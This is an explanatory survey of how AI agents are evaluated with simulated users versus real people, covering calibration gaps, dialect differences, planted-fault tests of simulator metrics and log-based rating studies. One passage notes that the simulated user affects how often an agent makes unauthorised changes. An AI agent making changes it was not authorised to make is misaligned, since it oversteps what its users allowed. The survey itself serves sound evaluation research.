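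Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used this measure with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. Before involving any people, the researchers ran all 115 retail tasks with four different models as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many people would take a gap of nearly 9 points between two agents as a sign that one is better, but here the agent was the same. (Each figure averages three runs that varied by about 3 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

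To choose tasks for the human comparison, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three from each of the six levels, so simulated success on these 18 tasks averages 50%. With participants in the United States, success averaged 45.2%, about 5 points lower, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

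The causes of failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and the customer alone for 40.0%. With human customers, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's tool use and miss how often the agent and its customers misunderstand each other.

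### Differences by dialect and country

An average over all users can also hide groups that the agent serves badly. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in the United States. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
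| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race or other differences between the two groups. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

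The larger calibration errors follow partly from the lower success rates. The simulated results are the same for every group and average 50%, so a group that averages 39.4% must have a calibration error of roughly 10 points or more. The errors still matter in practice, because a company that tested only with the simulated customer would estimate the agent's average success fairly well for one of these groups and poorly for the other.

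Giving the model a persona had mixed results. An Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the simulated customer's calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and home raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

### How much of the pattern comes from sorting the tasks

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users inflate agents' success overall. Seshadri and colleagues found that they make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Both results can hold, since simulated users can make tasks look easier on average while making some look harder. But part of the pattern Seshadri and colleagues found would appear even if simulated users behaved exactly like people.

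This is regression to the mean, which arises because the same five runs both sorted the tasks and supplied the simulated success rates. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), which puts the task in the 0% level. When people try the task, the agent succeeds 20% of the time, so the simulation appears to have underestimated it. Similarly, some tasks reach the 100% level by luck, and the agent does worse on them with people.

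We can roughly estimate how large the effect could be by assuming that people and simulated users are identical and that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A task with $k$ successes in five runs then has an expected true success rate of $(k+1)/7$.

| Simulated success in five runs (%) | Expected success with people (%) | Apparent error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 too low |
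| 20 | 29 | 9 too low |
| 40 | 43 | 3 too low |
| 60 | 57 | 3 too high |
| 80 | 71 | 9 too high |
| 100 | 86 | 14 too high |

Even with perfect simulated users, this calculation gives an average error of 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues measured. Sorting could account for about half of the gap on the hardest tasks, where the calculation predicts 14% and people reached 30.8%. It explains little of the gap at the 60% level, where the calculation predicts 57% and people reached 39.0%. The gap at the 60% level is therefore better evidence that simulated users differ from real people, but it rests on only three tasks, and under the same assumption the average of three such tasks would vary by about 10 points by chance.

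Another result suggests that the levels are unstable. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. They took this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but under the assumption above, about 11 would have moved even with the same prompt. All these effects are smaller if most tasks are either nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

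An evaluator can avoid the problem by sorting tasks with one set of runs and measuring success with another. Zhou and colleagues come close to this by sorting on the average success across all 31 simulated users, so chance results from any one model have little effect. By their measure, two groups of people differed by 8.1 points, a sensible baseline for judging a simulated user. GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6, not far above that baseline, while GPT-3.5-turbo's was 33.9.

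Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human baseline exactly, at 8.1, but its overall index was only 60.3 because its writing was so unlike a person's. A simulated user can therefore give realistic success rates without behaving realistically. Such a user may be good enough for estimating how often an agent finishes its tasks, but not for testing clarifying questions, where the result depends on what the user says and when.

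### People who are only playing a part

The participants in both studies were also playing a role. They worked from written instructions about a stranger's order and had no money at stake, which could distort the comparison in either direction.

People who role-play customers can perform worse than real customers, who already know what they want. For example, a participant who overlooks a line in the instruction may ask for the wrong lamp, and the conversation then fails the automatic check. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on users may have this cause. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations with poor role-playing. This should reduce the problem, but in a test on 51 conversations the model also rejected 6 of the 40 good ones.

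Assigning people a task can also make them look too cooperative, because somebody told to book a flight won't decide against flying. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied customers with a real choice, using 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales agent and its customers, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. For customers who eventually paid, the real and simulated messages were very similar. Customers who never paid resisted the sale in 25.1% of their real messages, but their simulated counterparts did so in only 13.5% and more often considered the purchase. Telling the simulated customer that it could be bored or impatient hardly changed the contrast between buyers and non-buyers. A comparison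 with role-players would probably miss this difference, because people assigned to make a purchase don't decide against it either.

Both tau-bench studies also cover only customer service, and each had people talk to a single agent, GPT-5.2 in one and GPT-4o in the other. Both models are now old. Neither study provides much evidence about a developer who works with a coding agent for three hours.

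### Shopping, planning and ordinary chat

Studies in other settings mostly also find that simulated users say too much and are too easily pleased. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or lessons with an AI assistant to 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The model wrote 178 tokens per turn, compared with 37 for people. It gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations and promised to follow the advice in 96%, compared with 25% and 14% for people. The people and the model used different assistants, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

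*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency when comparing simulated users with real users from 1,000 chats across 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to songwriting. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when playing a user with a persona made for the task. Simulated users also revealed more about their supposed lives and plans, which gives an assistant context it would normally have to ask for.

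A simulated user may behave like people in general but still poorly match a specific person. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each did two shopping tasks with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and a language model with a detailed profile of each person then repeated them. The number of turns was similar, 1.9 for people and 2.1 for the model. But the model chose the same product as the person in only 1.3% of cases, and the similarity between their sequences of actions was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. They usually agreed on whether to buy at all, but this is weak evidence of a match because every person bought something. The study also didn't measure how consistent people are with themselves, and a person who repeated the task a week later might choose a different product as well.

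Training on real conversations can make simulated users more realistic. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, fine-tuned small models on about 88,000 support chats from a telecoms company. Volunteers compared conversations without knowing which were real, and rated those by a fine-tuned Qwen model with only half a billion parameters almost as realistic as the real ones. They ranked GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, last. But a trained classifier could tell the Qwen conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time, so they differed from real customers' conversations in ways the volunteers didn't notice. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, report a similar result for clothes shopping, where simulated users built from human data did better than a prompted one, but none was fully realistic.

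The finding that simulated users push back too little does not hold for every newer model. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took 1,777 real chats in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with simulated ones. Four of the five simulated users pushed back more often than real people. The table shows results for the main one, GPT-6 Luna, split by whether a language model judged the assistant to be correct.

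| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back (%) | GPT-6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsed the user's view, correctly | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsed the user's view, incorrectly | 12.2 | 58.1 |

Real users objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, whereas GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if that meant arguing against the belief it was supposed to hold. The other GPT model and two of the three Claude models responded to disagreement more as real users did, so an evaluator can't assume that one model's behavior applies to another.

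In tests of feedback, a simulated manager who behaves like GPT-6 Luna will sometimes complain about correct work, but more than twice as often about mistakes. Her complaints therefore mainly test whether the agent accepts valid corrections, and only weakly test whether it stands by correct work. She may also explain each mistake, whereas people often just say that the result is wrong, as they did in Ask2Decide. Huang relied on language models to label the messages, and the chats weren't agent tasks, but an evaluator who wants mistaken complaints should still write them into the script.

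### Simulation as a first comparison

Simulated users are still useful. Seshadri and colleagues expected four conversations to take a participant 35 to 40 minutes. At that pace, comparing ten agents on 165 tasks with three runs each would take nearly 800 hours of people's time, and developers would have to repeat the study after every change to an agent. Simulated users can complete the conversations overnight and follow the same instructions for every agent. That is enough to find agents that crash, ignore the user or fail most of the tasks. Sun and colleagues likewise recommend simulated shoppers for early testing.

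Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the ranking holds. If simulation inflates every agent's score equally, the ranking stays the same. Neither tau-bench study could test this, because people talked to only one agent in each.

There is good reason to doubt that tests with simulated users can distinguish agents that differ in how they collaborate. For example, if a simulated manager states a rule about email without being asked, an agent that would have asked for the rule gets the same score as one that would have guessed.

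## Testing a simulated user before relying on it

Evaluators who can't afford to hire people for every run can still test how far to trust the model that plays the sales manager. They can rank the agents once with simulated users and once with real ones, and see whether the rankings match. They can check whether simulated users as a group behave like real users, for instance in how often they complain. They can also check in individual conversations whether the simulated manager kept her own goal, rules and manner. For example, she might forget her ban on touching archived records, or start writing database commands for the agent.

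A simulated user can pass one test and fail another. For example, if a simulated manager sounds exactly like the real one but praises every result, her feedback doesn't help the evaluator choose between two agents.

### Ranking agents as people would

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluations with simulated users rank chat assistants the same way real users do. In 909 conversations, 107 people worked with nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a model judge rated the assistants. The researchers averaged the ratings by assistant and by the problem's difficulty or the document's type, giving 27 groups for each kind of task. They compared the people's averages with the judge's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

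GPT-4o reached 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents without a description of the person it was playing, and 0.77 and 0.70 with a profile of each real user. The best profile for maths covered only how the person interacted, such as the length of their messages. The best profile for documents also covered their background knowledge, preferences and writing style. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about ten cents, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a real one.

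Some of this agreement may not reflect differences between the assistants. If every assistant gets lower ratings on harder problems, a simulated user can reproduce that pattern without telling good assistants from bad ones. The profiles also came from the same conversations whose ratings they helped to reproduce. A person who got poor help may seem critical by nature, so the profile may contain information about the rating.

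No simulated user could match every individual rating, because people also disagree with each other. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the conversation differed by more than one point in 42% of cases.

### Exposing an agent's failures

A simulated user can also be useful for finding faults, even if nobody intends to rank agents with it. Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, measure how much of an agent's behaviour the simulated user brings out. If $q_i$ is the share of the agent's tool calls that go to tool $i$, and the agent has $N$ tools, one of their coverage scores is

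$$-\frac{\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i}{\log_2 N}.$$

VISTA scores how evenly the agent uses its tools, from 0 if it only ever uses one to 1 if it uses all of them equally. VISTA also measures cost, counts the distinct failures that a model judge finds, and checks whether the simulated user's messages fit its goal, profile and knowledge.

The researchers' own simulated user can both operate a website and fetch data directly through an API. In 100 conversations with a shopping agent, it exposed 79 failures, compared with 69 for a user limited to the website and 64 for one limited to the API.

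In one conversation, the agent asked for an order number. The combined user gave only the number, and the agent wrongly concluded that the order didn't exist. The website user had read several account pages while looking for the number and volunteered the extra details, so the agent succeeded and the test didn't reveal the failure. Yet the website user's messages were consistent with its goal 99.3% of the time across the shopping conversations, so consistency with a goal is weak evidence that a simulated user reveals information at the right time. Lu and colleagues note that their measures don't directly estimate how well an agent will do once deployed.

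### Following its own instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) directly tests whether the simulated user follows its instructions, including those about when to reveal information. For each of 375 customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the user's private instructions into about six criteria, and a conversation passed only if the user met them all. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, while seven different models played the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the user.

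In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke its instructions. The most common fault was revealing information too early. One customer opened with his name and phone number before the agent asked for either. This fault lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 percentage points on average, so an evaluator who looked at success rates alone would probably miss it. But in successful conversations, agents asked an average of 0.26 fewer questions when the user revealed too much, which would distort a test of clarifying questions.

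The model judge missed some faults. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated user failed to make a required change to its phone, but the judge still passed 23 of these conversations on every criterion.

### Planting faults to test the measures

A simulated user may get a high score because it is good or because the measure doesn't detect its faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (November 2026) distinguish between these possibilities by creating faults on purpose.

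The researchers started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on products such as apps, games and designs. From each session, a language model extracted a profile of the user's goal, constraints, manner and reasons for stopping. In the control replay, GPT-5.6 Terra played that user with a new agent. The faulty replay repeated the session with the same kind of agent, but with one change to the simulated user's setup.

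They tested the measures from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, the similarity index from the earlier comparison of 31 simulated users with people, and their own new suite. The table, derived from the published results, shows which faults three of the older suites caught.

| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | No | No | No |
| Stays dissatisfied because the original agent did badly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
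| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops too early | No | No | Yes |
| States all its requirements in the first two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No |
| Forgets its constraints | No | No | Yes |
| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helps the agent debug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switches language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total caught | 6 | 5 | 6 |

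The similarity index caught none of the ten, and the new suite caught all of them.

The new suite works at three levels. For ranking agreement, a model judge labels the simulated user's reactions to each agent. Acceptances count for the agent, and corrections and rejections count against it. Ending the session also counts in the agent's favour, which seems generous, since people also leave because they have given up. The researchers then compare the resulting ranking with one based on real users' reactions.

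The suite compares groups of users by what they do, how they write, how they react to errors and how much of the information they provide. For single conversations, it checks the simulated user's goal, constraints and manner against the original session.

### What it takes to catch a fault

The paired comparison subtracts the faulty replay's score from the control's for the same session and agent. A measure detects the fault if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average difference is above zero. For measures of groups, the researchers drew 200 samples of 100 sessions each and required the control group to score higher in at least about 97.5% of them. A suite is credited with detecting the fault if any of its measures passes at any level.

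This rule is lenient. SimulatorArena gets credit for detecting simulated users who approve broken work because its writing-style measure scored their messages as less like the real user's, even though its rating of the agent rose by about one point out of ten. The new suite's constraint check detected early stopping, but it scored the control higher in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half.

The filtering test is harder because the score must separate good replays from faulty ones across different sessions, as an evaluator would need to do to discard bad conversations. Suppose a short session scores 90 in the control replay and 80 in the faulty one, and a long session scores 60 and 50. The measure passes the paired comparison because the control replay scores higher in both sessions. But an evaluator who keeps everything above 70 will keep the short session's faulty replay and discard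 the long session's good one.

The researchers report filtering as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good replay scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. In this example it is 0.75, because the good replay scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the measure tends to score faulty replays above good ones.

Across the five faults that affect single conversations, the new suite's best measure had an AUROC of only 0.62. A threshold that let through 5% of faulty replays kept only 10% of the good ones. The same measure kept 68% of real users' conversations, but that comparison is easier because any general difference between people and simulations can also help separate the two groups.

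### Groups in which only some users are faulty

A simulated user is more likely to approve broken work occasionally than in every conversation. The researchers therefore replaced 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the good replays in a group with faulty ones, and tested whether each measure still gave the better score to the group without faults. The table shows the AUROC for some of the measures.

| Fault | Measure | 10% faulty | 25% faulty | 50% faulty | All faulty |
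|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves broken work | New suite, mix of user actions | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Approves broken work | SimulatorArena, writing style | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Approves broken work | VISTA, fit with user's knowledge | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Stops too early | New suite, mix of user actions | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Stops too early | SWE-Together, best measure | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
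| Favours one agent | New suite, agent ranking | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The measure based on the mix of user actions detected simulated users who approved broken work in every draw of the paired comparison. But when up to half of the users in a group had this fault, it usually scored the faulty group as better. The new suite's other group measures also did no better than chance on these mixed groups.

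The way the score works suggests a reason. It adds up the overlap between simulated and real users for each kind of action $a$:

$$S = 100 \sum_a \min(p_a^{\text{sim}}, p_a^{\text{real}}),$$

where $p_a$ is the share of messages of that kind. Suppose 40% of real users' messages tell the agent to go ahead, compared with 10% for the good simulated users and 80% for the faulty ones. The good group scores 70. If a quarter of its users are faulty, the share rises to 27.5% and the score to 87.5. If half are faulty, the score is 95. Only when all of them are faulty does it fall to 60. The faulty users make up for the good ones' reluctance, and the average looks more human.

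Zhou, Hsu and colleagues similarly explain that stopping their control replays early made them look more realistic because the replays ran longer than real sessions.

### An objection to the planted-fault study

The researchers chose both the faults and the measures, and some of the faults closely match a measure. For example, one fault removes the user's constraints, and one measure checks whether the user kept them. The new suite was therefore likely to catch most of these faults.

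The paper doesn't discuss this objection, but it offers a partial defence by giving the source of each fault. Six came from earlier research and three from failures the researchers had seen in their own replays. The language switch is a basic defect that any suite should catch. The researchers also applied the same rule to every suite and published the results where their own suite did badly.

The sources show that the faults are realistic, but not that the new suite would catch a fault its designers hadn't considered. The older suites were also at a disadvantage because the researchers adapted them to a setting they weren't built for. A fairer test would have other researchers plant new faults once the measures are final.

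Some verdicts are also debatable. In one session, a real user who wanted to make a YouTube channel with AI chose alternate history as the topic, while the simulated user chose mysteries of the internet. This counted as a major change of goal in the new suite but received full marks on measures from VISTA and SWE-Together. However, the real user had picked one of the agent's suggestions, and the simulated user was talking to a different agent. A person offered other ideas might also have chosen another topic.

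### No simulated user led at every level

The researchers then scored six simulated users on 351 real sessions, using nine agents for the ranking. Three of the simulated users had profiles and differed only in their underlying model. MIMESIS-9B is a small model trained to play users. All scores are out of 100.

| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Behaviour as a group | Single conversations | Overall |
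|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

None of the simulated users led at all three levels, so an evaluator has to choose which level matters most. The overall average doesn't show this trade-off, and the one-point gap between the top two averages is too small to matter. SimulatorArena's user was best at ranking agents. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from real users, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order. The Sonnet 5 user matched on 26 pairs, and guessing would match on about 18.

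Simulated users that behaved realistically didn't always rank agents well. MIMESIS-9B and the τ²-bench user came second for group behaviour but last and second to last for ranking agents. In one pair of replays, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. It called both results "perfect", although one agent delivered image files and the other only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere.

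*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) likewise recommends checking directly whether simulated users reproduce the outcomes of real conversations, instead of assuming that natural-sounding ones will.

### Training a model to play the user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 344,000 real chats to write the user's side of a conversation, rather than prompting an assistant to act like a user. One of these models, UserLM-8b, takes a broad goal and the conversation so far, then writes the next user message or ends the conversation.

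One test measures whether a model stays in the user's role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A model that then supplies an answer has reverted to acting as an assistant. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role 39% of the time, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 80%, and UserLM-8b 94%. When the assistant tried to change the subject, GPT-4o kept to its original goal 71% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 89%, and UserLM-8b 95%.

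A plausible explanation is the way assistants are trained. Developers reward them for answering questions, stating things fully and going along with the other party, whereas a person seeking help leaves things out, insists on their own goal and stops when they have had enough. A model that has learned the assistant's habits more thoroughly may be less able to drop them when simulating a user.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that better assistants make worse simulated users. Its table doesn't support this as a general rule, since GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on three of six measures and lost on the other three. Newer results support the weaker claim that a better assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user. Jain and Sandhu found that Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations, compared with 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about a tenth of the cost.

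Training a model to simulate users has drawbacks too. On maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic conversations. But UserLM-8b also conveyed slightly less of the required information and often added its own demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, so GPT-4o may have failed some tasks because the simulated user described them wrongly. An evaluator would have to control what UserLM-8b can add in a test that depends on exact facts, such as the definition of a duplicate.

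### A checking procedure

The evaluator should first run every agent with at least two simulated users built on different models, keeping the tasks and instructions the same, and rerun one combination unchanged to measure the noise. When Chen and colleagues changed the user's model in AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5's success varied with a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points. Seshadri and colleagues found a gap of nearly 9 points on retail tasks, so stability on one benchmark doesn't guarantee stability on another. Each test used a single agent, so neither shows whether agents would keep the same ranking with a different simulated user.

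All agents in a comparison need the same simulated user. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) found that the user affects even how often an agent makes unauthorised changes, for instance through whether it volunteers identifying details.

Next, people should audit a random sample of conversations, including successful ones. For every fact the simulated manager states, they should check whether it appears in her instructions and whether the agent had asked for it. They should also check that the log records any action she claims to have taken. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 replies from their simulated user and found that four were wrong. Even if a sample of 50 conversations contains no faults, the true share of conversations with faults could still be about 6%.

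Auditors need this checklist because faults are hard to spot from a general impression. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues asked people to pick out the faulty replay in each pair, participants scored only 56%, with half credit for unsure answers. An evaluator can test the auditors by planting a few faults, such as a manager who reveals the email rule in her first message.

The audit should also cover the profile. In one of the study's examples, an agent had chosen two speech programs, but the extracted profile listed them as the user's own requirements.

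If the audit finds a fault, the evaluator should correct the simulated user and rerun the affected tasks for every agent. Discarding only the failed conversations would inflate the scores, because a leaked fact can also turn a failure into a success.

People should then repeat some of the easy and hard tasks with all the agents, or at least with those whose ranking matters. Zhou, Sun and colleagues point out that success with a simulated user shows only that the agent can handle that user. Three agents are too few to check the ranking convincingly, because a random ranking would be correct one time in six. With five agents, the chance falls to one in 120.

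The evaluator should publish the name of the model that played the user, its instructions, the rate of faults found in the audit, and the agents' ranking with each simulated user and with people. If two agents swap places when people replace the simulated user, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the result from people should decide between them. If chance could explain the difference, the evaluator should report a tie.

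## Running the evaluation with real people

An evaluator can recruit participants and assign them tasks, ask experts to bring their own tasks, or study logs of ordinary use.

Assigned tasks give the evaluator the most control. Every agent can work on the same customer database with the same duplicates, and a verifier can check the result. But participants act on someone else's wishes, like the 451 people who played customers in tau-bench, and a bad merge doesn't affect them. The evaluator also has to write the tasks and pay for every session.

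Experts who bring their own tasks know what they want and have to live with the result. But their tasks all differ, so the evaluator has no ready-made verifier and needs to randomly assign many tasks to each condition for the differences to average out. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced developers do some of their own tasks with AI tools and some without. Fortune reported that the developers expected the tools to speed them up, but the tools slowed them down.

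METR (2026) ran a follow-up and judged its results unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Its time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. A comparison of two agents could lose participants in the same way if developers refuse to use the one they like less.

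Logs cost little per session and record real work with real stakes. But the evaluator can only infer what each user wanted. Users also choose their own agents, so if experts prefer one agent, it will look better than it is.

### Sharing a workspace with the agent

The assigned tasks in *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. The person and the agent share a workspace, and either can edit the work at any time or send several messages without waiting for a reply. The software notifies the agent when the shared work changes, when a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a while. The inactivity notification keeps the two from waiting for each other indefinitely, according to Snorkel AI's *Collaborative Gym* (2026), the transcript of a talk by lead author Yijia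 Shao.

Two measures cover the outcome: the share of sessions that deliver a result, and the quality of the delivered results. Two others cover the process: the person's satisfaction, from 1 to 5, and how evenly the two sides share the initiative. If $p_i$ is the share of initiative-taking messages that come from side $i$, the last measure is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side takes all the initiative. If the sales manager sends three of ten such messages and the agent seven, $H$ is 0.88. It would also be 0.88 the other way round, so it doesn't show who led or whether they should have.

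Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions with an agent built on GPT-4o. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o also played the user, and each session had a limit of 30 steps. The win rate is how often real users preferred the joint result to one that an autonomous agent produced from the opening request.

| Task | Win rate (%) | 95% interval | Satisfaction | Delivered with people (%) | Delivered with simulated users (%) |
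|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86 | 76–96 | 3.78 | 100 | 74 |
| Related work | 66 | 53–79 | 3.06 | 100 | 97 |
| Data analysis | 74 | 62–86 | 4.06 | 100 | 89 |

The win rates show that a person and an agent together do better than the agent alone, but not how much the agent's collaboration contributed. The autonomous agent never received what the person knew, and the people did part of the work themselves. Between 21% and 32% of their actions directly changed the workspace. Shao acknowledges in the talk that the gains could come from the person's work. An evaluator could test this by having people spend the same amount of time improving the autonomous agent's draft.

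People also made sure the work got finished, which simulated users often didn't. This matters because the quality score covers only delivered results. GPT-4o's travel plans averaged 0.67 with simulated users and 0.59 when it worked alone, but it delivered a larger share of its plans alone (87%). If an undelivered plan counts as zero, the averages fall to 0.49 with simulated users and 0.52 alone.

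Communication failures, such as not telling the user about progress, were the most common, occurring in 65% of sessions with people and 80% of those with simulated users. Poor awareness of the situation, such as repeating a question the user had already answered, was the next most common, at 40% and 47%. Failures to recognise the limits of the tools or environment were about twice as common with people (28%) as with simulated users (13%), so a test with only simulated users would have understated them.

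In another test, professionals tried the same agent with and without enforced turns, and 70% of the 20 participants on each task preferred working without them. If participants had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time, but satisfaction with travel planning was also higher without enforced turns, at 3.95 compared with 3.55. These agents used 2024 models, but the interface still matters. In later work that Shao describes, people from the general public did significantly better with Anthropic's Cowork than with Claude Code, although the two share a model and harness. Cowork needs no terminal and shows a checklist of the agent's progress.

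### Combining real and predicted ratings

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied ordinary use of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, across 15,000 users and over 36,000 sessions. Using their method, PULSE, they randomly assigned one version of the agent to each new conversation. Users could rate the agent's work from one to five stars whenever it stopped.

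Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, so the researchers trained a model to predict the rest from 15 features, such as the user's tone and whether the agent's code was pushed to the shared project. For each version, the estimated average rating is

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unrated}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}}\right),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average real rating and each $\bar f$ is an average predicted rating. Suppose users give an average of 4.0 stars, and the model predicts 3.9 for those sessions but 3.7 for the unrated ones. The rated sessions were apparently a little better than usual, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate falls to 3.8. If the model consistently predicts too high or too low, the error cancels out. The less the predictions track real ratings, the closer $\lambda$ should be to zero.

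The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, but users who gave ratings sent more messages. The other differences were small.

Chen and colleagues report that predictions narrowed their confidence intervals by almost 40% on average. This is hard to reconcile with the predictions' correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings. With 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, that correlation should narrow an interval by about 4%, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. The model may have trained on some of the ratings it later predicted, which would make the intervals too narrow. An evaluator should train the prediction model on separate sessions.

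Users rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven benchmarks. For writing code from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark, but users rated it 18% lower. For underspecified bug reports, it scored 16 points higher on Ambig-SWE, but users rated it 6% lower. Across the seven kinds of task, the correlation between the benchmark differences and the rating differences was −0.18 in the paper's table and −0.11 in its text. Seven points are too few to distinguish either figure from zero, and some groups had as few as 35 ratings. Benchmarks and ratings matched better for an earlier pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, with a correlation of 0.66.

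### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Logs also record when an agent asks for clarification and when its user interrupts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined both in Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step, so they were probably watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

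*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer questions than Anthropic's study did, in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts. The two studies cover different users and periods, and may count different things as a request for clarification. In Anthropic's data, only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches.

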